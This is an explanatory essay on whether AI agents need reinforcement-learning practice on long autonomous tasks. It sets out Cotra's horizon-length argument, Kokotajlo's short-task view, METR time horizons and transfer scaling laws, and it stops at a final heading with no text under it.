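# Do AI agents need training on long autonomous work to become competent at it?

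## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions through tools. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Many jobs people give agents are small. For example, a programmer pastes in a bug report, and the agent reads a few files, changes some lines, runs the tests and stops after ten minutes. Other jobs are very large, such as spending two weeks building a software project from a description while the person who wrote it is away.

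Unattended work on that scale already happens. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, agents rebuild existing programs without access to the source code. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Runs on many other coding benchmarks last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Cursor, which makes programming tools, had many thousands of agents work on a web browser for a week. Its chief executive wrote that the result "kind of works", Fortune (2026) reported.

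An agent that fixes a small bug can find out within minutes whether its change worked, and the model can read the whole record of the job at once. In a two-week project, a design choice from the first day may cause problems on the ninth, and by then the record may be too long for the model to read at once. The question is whether an agent can become good at such projects only by practising on them, or whether skill from reading text and fixing small bugs carries over. Forecasters disagree about the answer, and describing their disagreement accurately requires defining some terms first.

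### How developers make an agent

The process starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model it presents in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. A model picks up a great deal about programming this way, but it sees very little of what an agent does. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that pretraining collections usually contain almost no agent interactions. They add that developers typically feed in the text in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, too short for a whole software repository. (DeepSeek's model is an exception: it began at 64,000 tokens and went up to a million.)

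Next the model imitates recorded runs. A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions and what it observed. The model still predicts the next token, but developers usually score only its predictions of the agent's actions, not of the tools' replies, so it learns to choose commands without learning to make up their output. Singhal and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, begin this in a stage they call midtraining. About a tenth of their material is agent runs, and most of the rest comes from ordinary software work, including whole repositories, proposed changes, edit histories and build logs. Their collection holds over a million runs and 30 million tool calls, an average of thirty calls or fewer per run. They keep the best runs for supervised fine-tuning, a shorter stage of imitation that follows. Not every developer keeps these stages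 separate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data already includes tool-use runs, some of them left over from its developers' own reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. DeepSeek's engineers define a task as a problem, an environment to work in, and a system that verifies the result. They use agents to produce coding tasks in bulk. One agent picks a starting point in a real project and decides what to check, including which failing functions should work afterwards and which working functions must keep working. Another sets up the files and tests in an isolated container. Several more then attempt the task, and an inspecting agent checks their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. A single attempt can be long in current training.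 *Kimi K3* (2026), a paper on a large Chinese model, describes RL on attempts of a million tokens, with saved states for both the attempt and its sandbox.

A score has to become a change in the model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company describes using a method called group relative policy optimisation for this. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt *i*, with score R_i, gets the value

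A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25, so each pass gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the passing attempts more likely and every token in the failing attempts less likely.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many actions in a run deserve praise or blame for its result. Giving every token the same reward or penalty leaves this problem unsolved. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup for fixing reported software bugs in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens a run. If the third turn contained the mistake that made the run fail, the dozens of sensible turns after it would receive the same penalty.

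DeepSeek trains separate specialists in this way and then merges them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own runs, and training moves its choice of each token toward what the specialists would have chosen at that point.

Users work with the finished model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed at this point. The agent can still learn in a limited sense, from what is in its current input. This is called in-context learning. If the agent discovers at step 5 that a project's tests need a special setting, it can use that setting at step 50 because the discovery is still in its input. When a run grows too long for the input, the harness has to shorten the record of the run or move parts of it elsewhere. In one test of web research, Kimi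 (2026) had its harness compress the record once it reached 300,000 tokens.

### Four things people call "length"

People use "length" and "horizon" for at least four quantities, and one MirrorCode task is enough to distinguish them. The task is to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did it almost perfectly.

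**Human time** is how long a skilled person would need to complete a task. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI assistance. From here on, "task length" means human time unless stated otherwise.

**Clock time** is how long the agent takes, which for gotree was 14 hours. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. This ratio varies. Kimi describes an astrophysics project that its model finished in about two hours and that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Clock time also depends on factors unrelated to the task, such as server speed.

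**The number of steps or tokens** measures how much the agent does. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from the amount of text a model can take in at once, since a harness can fit a long task into a short input by summarising as it goes. For gotree, the only figure available is the limit on Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which is 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Large totals can be misleading. Cursor's week of work came from thousands of agents, so we can infer little from the total about how long any one of them kept going. METR also points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

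**Reward delay** is the time between an action and the score that reflects it. Suppose a developer used gotree as a training task and scored only the finished program. The reward for a choice made in the first hour, such as how to store the data, would come some 13 hours later, while the reward for the last edit would come within minutes. Now suppose the developer scored each of the 40 commands as soon as the agent finished it. If the commands took equal time, a score would arrive about every twenty minutes, but the human time for the task would be the same. Conversely, a ten-minute bug fix has a very long delay if the only accurate measure of it is whether customers complain next month.

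Reward delay is one factor in "effective horizon length", a concept from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI forecasting that AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes. Effective horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Long reward delays increase it, as do rare or noisy scores, chance in how actions turn out, and rare but important situations.

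### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of agents on long tasks uses human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR gives each agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert, in most cases by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the time horizon, the curve has the form

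probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half. This does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

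In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Despite its name, the figure measures the difficulty of the work. A time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent can run for two hours on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

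The same note warns against giving an agent every job shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. It also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The human times come from people who are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project might finish a two-hour task much faster.

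There are few measurements for long tasks. When METR (2026) announced its current set of 228 tasks, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for just five of those. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this set. METR has tracked how time horizons grow from one model to the next, but a time horizon alone doesn't show how an agent was trained, so two agents with the same horizon may have had very different practice.

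### What "need" and "training" could mean

The sentence "agents need training on long autonomous work" combines several claims. The mildest is that the training material has to contain long runs, whoever produced them. Records of human work might be enough. Singhal and colleagues already include documents that give the first state of a file, the real edits to it in order (sometimes several dozen), and its final state. Anyone who rejects even this claim is counting on transfer, which means that training on one kind of task (here, short ones) improves performance on another (long ones).

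A stronger claim is that the agent must do the long runs itself, without supervision. A demonstration records situations that another worker got into, whereas an agent that practices gets into situations of its own making, including bad ones. Some training falls between the two. In DeepSeek's distillation, the model produces the runs itself, but the specialists guide it at every token, so it is hard to call the runs unsupervised.

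The third claim concerns learning after release. Continual learning is a lasting change in an agent's weights or stored memory that results from its work after deployment. Notes that an agent saves from one job and reads at the start of the next count, but in-context learning alone does not, because its effects disappear when the input is removed. DeepSeek's arrangement falls somewhere in between. Employees and outside partners who use its latest model can send back records of their sessions, and the company turns difficult or failed jobs into new RL tasks. A later model learns from this work, but the model that did it does not change. Someone could consistently hold that agents must learn on the job and that short tasks are good preparation for it.

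"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that agents can't become competent at long work without practicing it, or only that becoming competent without such practice takes longer and costs more. A single agent that handled two-week projects well after training with no long runs would refute the first claim but not the second, because its developer might have spent ten times as much on short tasks as a modest amount of long practice would have cost.

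## The view that agents must practise long tasks

The case for long practice starts with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, in which Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. Her biggest source of uncertainty was effective horizon length. She thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, a range of about a hundred million to one. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in during one second, or about three tokens of text.

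### Why a longer horizon should cost more

A model trained to predict text has a very short effective horizon, because it gets feedback on each guess from the real next word. An agent that spends eight hours on a program and gets one score at the end needs eight hours of experience for the same amount of feedback. If the tests are unreliable, it may need several eight-hour attempts to distinguish a real improvement from luck. If a change to the model only affects how the agent handles a corrupted backup, and one project in fifty has one, it may need fifty projects or more to tell whether the change helps.

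Cotra turned this into a formula:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters, or weights. K·P^α is the number of horizons' worth of experience the model needs, with α around 0.8 and K around 1,700. That number depends on the model's size, not the task, so training computation grows in proportion to the horizon. Training the same model with a one-week horizon instead of a one-minute horizon takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

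She used the formula to explain why nobody had yet trained a model to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second. This gives

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations,

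or about $200 million at 2020 prices. With a horizon of one second, the same model would have cost less than $60,000.

A transformative model would have to be far larger. Cotra's median estimate was about 10^31 operations for a typical horizon of half a minute, 3 × 10^34 for about nine hours, and 10^38 for about a year. She gave the nine-hour case the most weight, at 30%, with 20% for the half-minute case and 15% for the one-year case. The rest went to other ways of making the estimate.

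### Learning to learn

None of this shows that useful agents need a long horizon. Cotra expected models with horizons of minutes to handle customer service, routine programming and much of a research assistant's job. She doubted that such models could learn well enough to do everything else.

Someone who takes over a colleague's job or starts on a new research topic has to learn things that nobody prepared them for. Models learn very slowly through gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting their weights. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Decades of use had not made gradient descent dramatically more efficient, so Cotra guessed that developers would have to rely on meta-learning, which means using gradient descent to find a model with a better learning method of its own.

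To improve how well a model learns, a developer has to tell which of two versions learns better. The direct way is to teach both the same skill and compare the results, which takes three months if the skill takes three months to learn. Natural selection produced animals that learn quickly by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra therefore took months or years as a "naive" default for the horizon of meta-learning, while allowing that the real figure could be much lower.

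In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 in which Oliver Habryka questioned three forecasters, Cotra called this "by far the biggest reason" she had thought long training might be necessary. By then she had largely moved away from that conclusion, though she still thought models were poor learners. When GPT-3 translated an English sentence into French after seeing a few examples, it already knew both languages and learned from the examples only which task to do. Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet the same kind of brain can run a company. Cotra saw nothing like that "savannah-to-boardroom" generalisation in the models of 2023.

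A more ordinary version of the argument doesn't depend on evolution. If a developer trains a model to prove a list of short lemmas, somebody has already decided which lemmas are worth proving. A model that works for months on a hard theorem has to decide that for itself, and a bad choice can waste weeks. An agent that only ever fixes reported bugs never faces the consequences of its own decision about how to organise a program. This kind of judgement may be hard to score directly, but long practice would still reward it, because runs with poor judgement would tend to fail.

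### What people bring to a long project

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, supports the view with a comparison to human life. By adulthood a person has written term papers, finished video games and kept up friendships for years. The group's rough guess about models was that 90% of their training was next-token prediction and 9% was simple coding problems and short essays. (That guess is now old. The RL attempts of a million tokens that Kimi describes are neither.)

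A developer could have a model write more term papers than any human ever has, but AI Futures Project gives two reasons why this might not be enough. First, people also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years in which their ancestors sought mates and avoided predators, which are long projects too. Second, people learn from far fewer examples than models do. If a model needed to play a billion video games, at ten hours each, it would have to play for ten billion hours.

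The appeal to a lifetime of practice seems weak. Someone who completes a project every month from the age of 22 to 60 finishes about 450 of them, which is a tiny training set by the standards of machine learning. Either people inherit most of what they need for long projects or they carry it over from shorter ones, and proponents of the view deny that the second is possible for agents.

Inheritance is a better explanation, but it also has limits. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which Cotra took as a hint that there may be relatively little to learn over horizons of several years. She also pointed out that people can work toward outcomes more than a generation away, so the abilities natural selection gave them must work over periods some way beyond those over which it selected.

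### Agency as the hard part

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI and a participant in Habryka's dialogue, was sceptical for a different reason. Erdil expected AI systems to become very good at some things while keeping strange weaknesses elsewhere, and thought that in ten years they might still lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. In a later comment, Erdil wrote that mathematics and revenue had moved faster than expected, but that long-context coherence, agency and "executive function" had stayed roughly on trend.

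This view draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Evolution has had a very long time to improve how animals pursue goals in a messy world and almost none to improve how people do algebra, so a machine can overtake people at algebra long before it can run an errand. Erdil has argued that computers' speed advantage over people shrinks accordingly, from billions of times at arithmetic to about a thousand times at translation and less than ten times at agentic work such as web research. Kimi's astrophysics project doesn't fit the last figure well, since the model was about 20 to 40 times as fast as a researcher.

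Even if agency is hard, long practice may not be the remedy. A skill can be hard because it needs a larger model, more varied short tasks, or a kind of memory that current models lack. Erdil's argument is a reason to doubt that skill at mathematics turns into skill at managing a project, but it provides little evidence about whether fifty short projects would teach the same thing as one long one.

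Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, gave a more pessimistic version of this view in 2025. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method of reasoning that worked on problems of any length. Instead, each model seemed to have its own limit, and OpenAI had to train another model, o3, to get past o1's limit. Ruthenis expected the same pattern with agents. Practice on two-day tasks would produce an agent that could do two-day tasks, and each extension would require steeply, perhaps exponentially, more computation. On this view, agents would need long practice, but it would never give them a general ability to do long work.

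One reason to expect training on long tasks to be expensive is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a project has 100 stages, an agent gets each stage right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project. The agent will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. With 200 stages, it will succeed about once in 1.4 billion. If a developer scores attempts in groups of eight, as in the earlier example, the model will learn nothing from nearly every group, because all eight attempts will fail and get the same score.

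Real projects are more forgiving than this, because agents can notice mistakes and repair them. Developers can also lengthen tasks gradually, so that the agent still succeeds some of the time at each length. Ruthenis predicted that gradual lengthening would eventually stop working.

So far, time horizons appear to have grown faster than this view predicts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total computation for research and development with the time horizons of its agents from 2018 to 2025. Both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. If every extra hour of time horizon had multiplied the computation required, exponential growth in computation would have produced only linear growth in time horizon. Instead, time horizon roughly doubled each time computation doubled, which is closer to Cotra's rule. However, algorithms also improved over those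 years, so computation alone would have produced less growth, and the estimates of computation involve guesswork. METR also reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper on the subject.

AI Futures Project expects roughly the opposite of what Ruthenis expects. People handle long projects by remembering, organising, planning and splitting the work into smaller goals. An agent that acquired those habits might need fewer new skills to go from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks than it needed to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks.

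### Does the cost follow from the length?

Cotra's formula gives the compute needed to learn a task when H describes all of the training, but developers don't have to train that way. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that a model can first learn a related task, or a series of progressively harder versions, and then need only a small amount of data from the long task itself. Using the full length of the task in the formula will therefore overestimate the compute required.

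Epoch's example is running a company, where feedback can take months or years, up to a hundred million times as long as when balancing a pole on your hand. But a new manager learns a good deal from much faster feedback. For example, a customer turns down an offer the same afternoon, or a confused employee asks for clearer instructions the next morning.

People can also give early scores to choices whose results come much later. Cotra notes that small children brush their teeth for the approval of adults, long before they could learn from their dental bills. An experienced engineer could likewise score an agent's design on the first day of a project. These scores would be only as good as the engineer's judgement, which presumably came from seeing projects through to the end.

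Epoch thinks the rule may well hold when a model trains directly on a long task without such help. In reinforcement learning, a longer horizon makes the estimate of which way to change the model noisier, and reducing the noise takes proportionally more samples. The experimental evidence is less clear. Measured scaling exponents differ widely, even between very capable teams, and *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the multiplier for reinforcement learning can vary a lot between environments. Epoch draws what it calls a weak conclusion, that the rule is a poor tool for numerical forecasts. It suggests dividing training into phases and estimating each with its own horizon.

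There is some mathematical support for the claim that practising short tasks does not fully prepare agents for long ones. *Temporal Horizons in Forecasting* studies models that predict physical and other dynamical systems step by step. It proves that models fitted to short stretches predict worse over long ones, while models fitted to long stretches also do well on short ones. It also shows that training on long stretches is inherently harder. These models forecast but don't choose actions, so the result is at most suggestive for agents.

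The cost of training on long tasks depends on how many of them a model needs. Suppose 1% of a model's training samples last a year and the rest last a second. The average sample then lasts about three and a half days, and the year-long samples account for almost the whole cost. They would cost less than the one-second samples only if they made up fewer than about one in 32 million samples.

Cotra used a simple model of partial transfer, in which horizons increase tenfold at each step, from one second to about 32 years. If 80% of the samples go to one-second skills, 80% of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. The formula and range of tasks are the same, but the second case takes about 150,000 times as much compute. So we can infer little about the total from the fact that longer horizons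 take more compute, unless we also know how far skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones.

She gives one real example of a short horizon working in a long game, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. By her figures, a game lasts about 20 minutes, and the bot became strong with a horizon of about 2 minutes. Its fast fighting was so good that it could beat people over a whole game even though its strategy stayed mediocre. An advocate of short practice can fairly point out that the bot won, but a two-week software project may offer no equivalent of fast fighting to make up for mediocre strategy.

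### What would count against the view

Suppose an agent has trained only on tasks of up to an hour, and it completes each one-hour part of a forty-hour project 99% of the time when given the parts separately. If independent errors in the parts were the only source of failure, it would complete the whole project about 67% of the time. On this view, the actual figure would be clearly lower, because the agent would also forget earlier decisions, start from a bad plan or fail to notice that a plan had stopped working. Practice on long projects would then close the gap much more effectively than the same amount of computation used on more short tasks. The view would be wrong for projects of that kind if the agent reached 67% without further training, or if more short tasks closed the gap with as little computation.

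Success on long tasks by a leading commercial agent is weak evidence against this view, because its developer has probably already trained it on long runs. In a proper test, a developer would deliberately leave long runs out of training and, ideally, check how many records of long human projects were in the pretraining text. The test should also account for the harness, because if the agent receives one small job after another, whoever wrote the harness has done the planning.

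If Ruthenis's version is right, newer agents should have a larger time horizon, *h*, on METR's curve, but their success rate should still fall about as steeply beyond it. An agent with a general method for long work would have a much flatter curve, with a slope, β, close to zero, because length itself would hardly affect its success. Some slope would remain because tasks that take people longer are often harder in other ways.

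In Habryka's dialogue, Erdil agreed that one test of the argument about learning to learn would be persuasive. A developer uses platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels to train a model to play video games it has never seen. The model then gets its first first-person shooter and has to play decently after about a subjective hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would have brought a substantial change of mind about how soon AI could replace remote workers. Whether success would support the need for long practice depends on how the model was trained. If it had spent hours on each training game and been scored on how well it learned over that time, its success would fit Cotra's original argument. If it had trained only on text and tasks of a few minutes, the main reason she gave for long training would be gone.

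## The view that short tasks and a little long practice are enough

In Habryka's dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Cotra that the way to forecast AI was to estimate how much computation training would take. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and now leads AI Futures Project, thought it would take much less than Cotra did. He expected that, perhaps after a few years of tinkering, nearly all of the training could consist of short tasks, with long ones as a "cherry on top".

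### Kokotajlo's numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion predictions of what comes next. Kokotajlo claimed that the developer could probably get away with adding only 100 million tasks of a million seconds each, or fewer. A million seconds is 11.6 days without a break, or about seven working weeks of 40 hours. If each prediction covers one subjective second, the two parts are the same size:

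short part: 10^14 predictions × 1 second = 10^14 seconds

long part: 10^8 tasks × 10^6 seconds = 10^14 seconds

The short tasks and the long tasks each come to about 3 million years of experience. Adding the long tasks doubles the total, whereas making all 100 trillion datapoints a million seconds long would multiply it by a million. The average horizon of the mixture is only about two seconds.

The long part contains only one task for every million predictions, but it is still a lot of practice. Its hundred million projects, at seven working weeks each, would fill the careers of about 350,000 people. At Cotra's rate of three tokens per subjective second, they would amount to 300 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.1-Flash. The million-token attempts in Kimi's training are about a third as long as the tasks Kokotajlo had in mind.

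Kokotajlo offered these figures as an intuition and didn't derive them. Human learning provides some support for it. People complete only a few hundred projects in a career, after a childhood of learning to walk, talk and read with feedback that mostly comes within seconds. If they don't inherit the ability to manage projects, they must learn a lot from those few hundred.

### What a model can learn from text

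A small number of long tasks might be enough partly because the text a model trains on already describes a lot of work that took months or years. A two-page account of a failed software launch, for example, can describe a decision made in January in one paragraph and the breakdown it caused in November in the next. When the model predicts the second paragraph word by word from the first, it gets immediate feedback on a connection that took ten months to appear in real life.

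In the dialogue, Cotra said that models have an "ancestral memory" containing all sorts of information about human disciplines, so an agent doesn't have to learn it on the job. Training text also contains many examples of people recovering from mistakes, such as forum threads in which a programmer tries three fixes before one works. These examples matter because Kokotajlo thought agents would still make errors and would need to notice and repair enough of them for a large group of agents to keep making progress.

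But authors leave out parts of their work. A finished repository usually shows the design that worked, without the conversations that led the team to drop two others. Developers also typically pretrain models on short stretches of text, which can fit an account of a long project but not the full record of the work.

Reading about a mistake is also different from recognising one. A reader of the account of the failed launch probably learns from the title that it failed. An agent on the ninth day of a project sees only that the tests have become slow, and has to work out that the database design was wrong. On Kokotajlo's view, long practice would mainly teach the agent when to use knowledge it already has. That should take far fewer examples than teaching the knowledge from scratch, provided the agent has in fact learned it from text.

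### An estimate from a law of transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining saves in a simpler case. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much additional Python a model without pretraining would have needed to predict Python equally well. When Python was scarce, the results fitted the formula

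D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the "effective data transferred", the amount of additional Python that pretraining was worth. D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained model was trained on. Both are measured in characters. N is the model's number of parameters, excluding those that encode words and their positions.

For example, when a model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python after pretraining, the pretraining was worth about a thousand times that much Python. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the amount of Python that pretraining is worth by 2.4, while training it on ten times as much Python afterward multiplies that amount by only 1.5. Pretraining therefore helps most, relative to the amount of later training data, when there is little of that data, which would suit someone who hopes to train on only a few long tasks.

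We can apply the formula to Kokotajlo's numbers by treating one long task like one character of Python. For a model with 300 trillion parameters, roughly the size Cotra thought a transformative model might need, and 100 million long tasks, D_T comes to about 170 billion. Pretraining would make each long task as useful as about 1,700 without it. But if the model would need 10 trillion long tasks without pretraining, a plausible figure under Cotra's assumptions, it would still have less than 2% of what it needs.

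Soon after the formula appeared, a reader of Cotra's report used it to look for a mixture of short and long tasks that would need less computation. The reader assumed that the long task was ten million times as long as the short one, and found that a model 1,163 times larger would need only about 280 billion long tasks. Total computation seemed to fall about 17-fold compared with training the original model on long tasks alone. But the larger model also needs 1,163 times as much computation for each second of a long task, and the reader counted this increase only for the short data. When we count it for both, the mixture needs about 30 times more computation than the original model trained on long tasks alone, and no other increase in size reduces computation more than slightly.

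These results deserve little weight, whether or not they favour Kokotajlo. Hernandez and colleagues studied only transfer to Python, using models that predict the next token, and they say it is unclear how far their findings extend to reinforcement learning. The formula applies only to models with at most a tenth of the data they could make good use of. A 300-trillion-parameter model would be about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the researchers already called their estimates for GPT-3 speculative.

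The constants in the formula also depend on how similar the two kinds of data are. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, one constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on D_F fell from 0.18 to 0.096. Short agent tasks might likewise prepare a model for long projects much better than English prepares it for Python. Yet even with the other languages included, training on Python itself worked much better.

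*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that brings out the disagreement more clearly. It describes the prediction error of a model with 2.8 billion parameters as

error = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of data from the target task, and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. A, α and β are constants. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but G, the "transfer gap", stays the same. Once the first term is close to zero, only more data from the target task will help. If G is close to zero for long projects, a handful of long tasks will be sufficient after enough short practice. If G is large, adding more short tasks will eventually achieve almost nothing.

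### Why Cotra changed her mind

In 2020 Cotra treated language models trained on short tasks as one of several routes to transformative AI. By the time of the dialogue, "short horizon LLMs plus tinkering" seemed to her more like the default. She called this the biggest change in her updated forecast, and said Kokotajlo was one of the few people who had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build such systems.

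This was because Cotra had come to think that the first transformative systems could do without fast learning, not because models had turned out to be fast learners. If agents can speed up AI research enough, they can have an enormous effect without being good at unfamiliar jobs that provide little feedback. Developers can train them directly on machine learning engineering. An agent can also partly make up for being a weak learner by reasoning aloud about what it has just found out and storing its conclusions.

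So her change of mind supports only part of Kokotajlo's view. It is a reason to think short training is enough for some very important work, but it doesn't show that an agent with short training can take on long work in general. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected transfer to improve much in the next few years.

Cotra, who now works at METR, offered a different reason for optimism in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Several people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always have to be divided. Perhaps most of these years-long projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to contribute to a project of any size, with some agents assigning work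 to others and all keeping good records. Eighty hours is less than a third of Kokotajlo's million seconds, so the long practice wouldn't have to include anything longer.

She doubts that this will fully work, because people on large projects benefit from a sense of the whole that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that sense might take two months. The dividing would then itself be a task of about 350 working hours, and somebody would have to train an agent to do it.

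### The bet on many scored tasks

Leading AI companies now appear to be betting on something similar. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that the companies were focusing on using more computation for reinforcement learning. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, developers train agents on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of varied environments, and expect this to produce general problem-solving skill. That skill would include making progress on an open-ended task for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

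An agent might repair a database in one environment, analyse a survey in another and look for a security hole in a third. It needs different facts each time, but in all three its attempts succeed more often if it checks a result before relying on it and gives up on an approach that has failed twice. Reinforcement learning strengthens these habits in every environment, whereas knowledge of a particular database helps in only one. A two-week project would then require the agent to use the same habits many more times.

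Some habits help only in longer work, however. Careful notes are a waste of time in a ten-minute task, because the agent can still see everything it has done. A quick, ugly fix is also fine if nobody has to build on it later. Thousands of environments with short tasks could all reward the same bad habit. Varied environments make an agent less likely to learn tricks that work in only one of them, but they don't help it learn habits that none of them reward.

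Supporters of the bet worry less about the number of attempts. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as a person does. But a developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions with users.

Patel doubts that developers can turn everything into this kind of practice. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository, but can't run the same election a thousand times. Even practising purchases on a shopping site is difficult, because the site will detect the agents and block them. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications instead, and agents that are good at programming will make this easier. For now, though, much of the long practice in a mixture like Kokotajlo's would have to be software work. To run a political campaign, an agent trained on that mixture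 would have to apply its skills to a new subject as well as to a longer task.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A hundred million long tasks are enough only if the 100 trillion predictions have already taught the model most of what it needs. Someone who doubts that short practice carries over will choose a larger number. A billion long tasks would make the total 11 times the short part instead of twice, and 10 trillion would make it about 100,000 times. Kokotajlo's arithmetic shows how little extra training long tasks would require if transfer were strong, but it doesn't establish that transfer is strong. The argument from text doesn't settle this either, since it also depends on knowledge about projects turning into skill at running them.

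Models often do worse when their input is very long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that this may happen when developers train on short inputs and then offer long ones to users. Dwarkesh Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare agents for long ones. The hint is weak because Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model reads at once, and a harness can keep an agent's input within the trained length for weeks by shortening the record of its work.

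Better evidence would come from agents that keep improving when they work for longer than they ever did in training. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, calls a broader version of this "compute extrapolation". Let N be an amount of computation per task such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used no more than N. Fit a curve, f, to the model's performance up to N. If the model then spends a larger amount, C, on a task, we can write

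performance = f(N) + s × [f(C) − f(N)]

When s is 0, the additional computation achieves nothing, and when s is 1, the model improves as fast as it did within its training range. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 had an s close to 0, which fits what Ruthenis noticed about them. Companies began to achieve higher values only in the past twelve months, and perhaps only in areas like mathematics and cybersecurity, where an agent can easily tell whether it is making progress.

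A high value of s would be more than Kokotajlo's view requires. Tillman's definition allows at most 1% of training computation for tasks longer than the training range. Kokotajlo's mixture devotes half of its computation to million-second tasks, so those tasks would fall within the range.

But more computation doesn't always mean a longer task. A model might use it to try a short, difficult problem many times, which Tillman distinguishes from learning to do long tasks by training on short ones. The same caution applies to the finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional computation per task. Outsiders also rarely know how much computation a company allowed per task in training, so they usually can't tell where the training range ended.

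### What the view predicts

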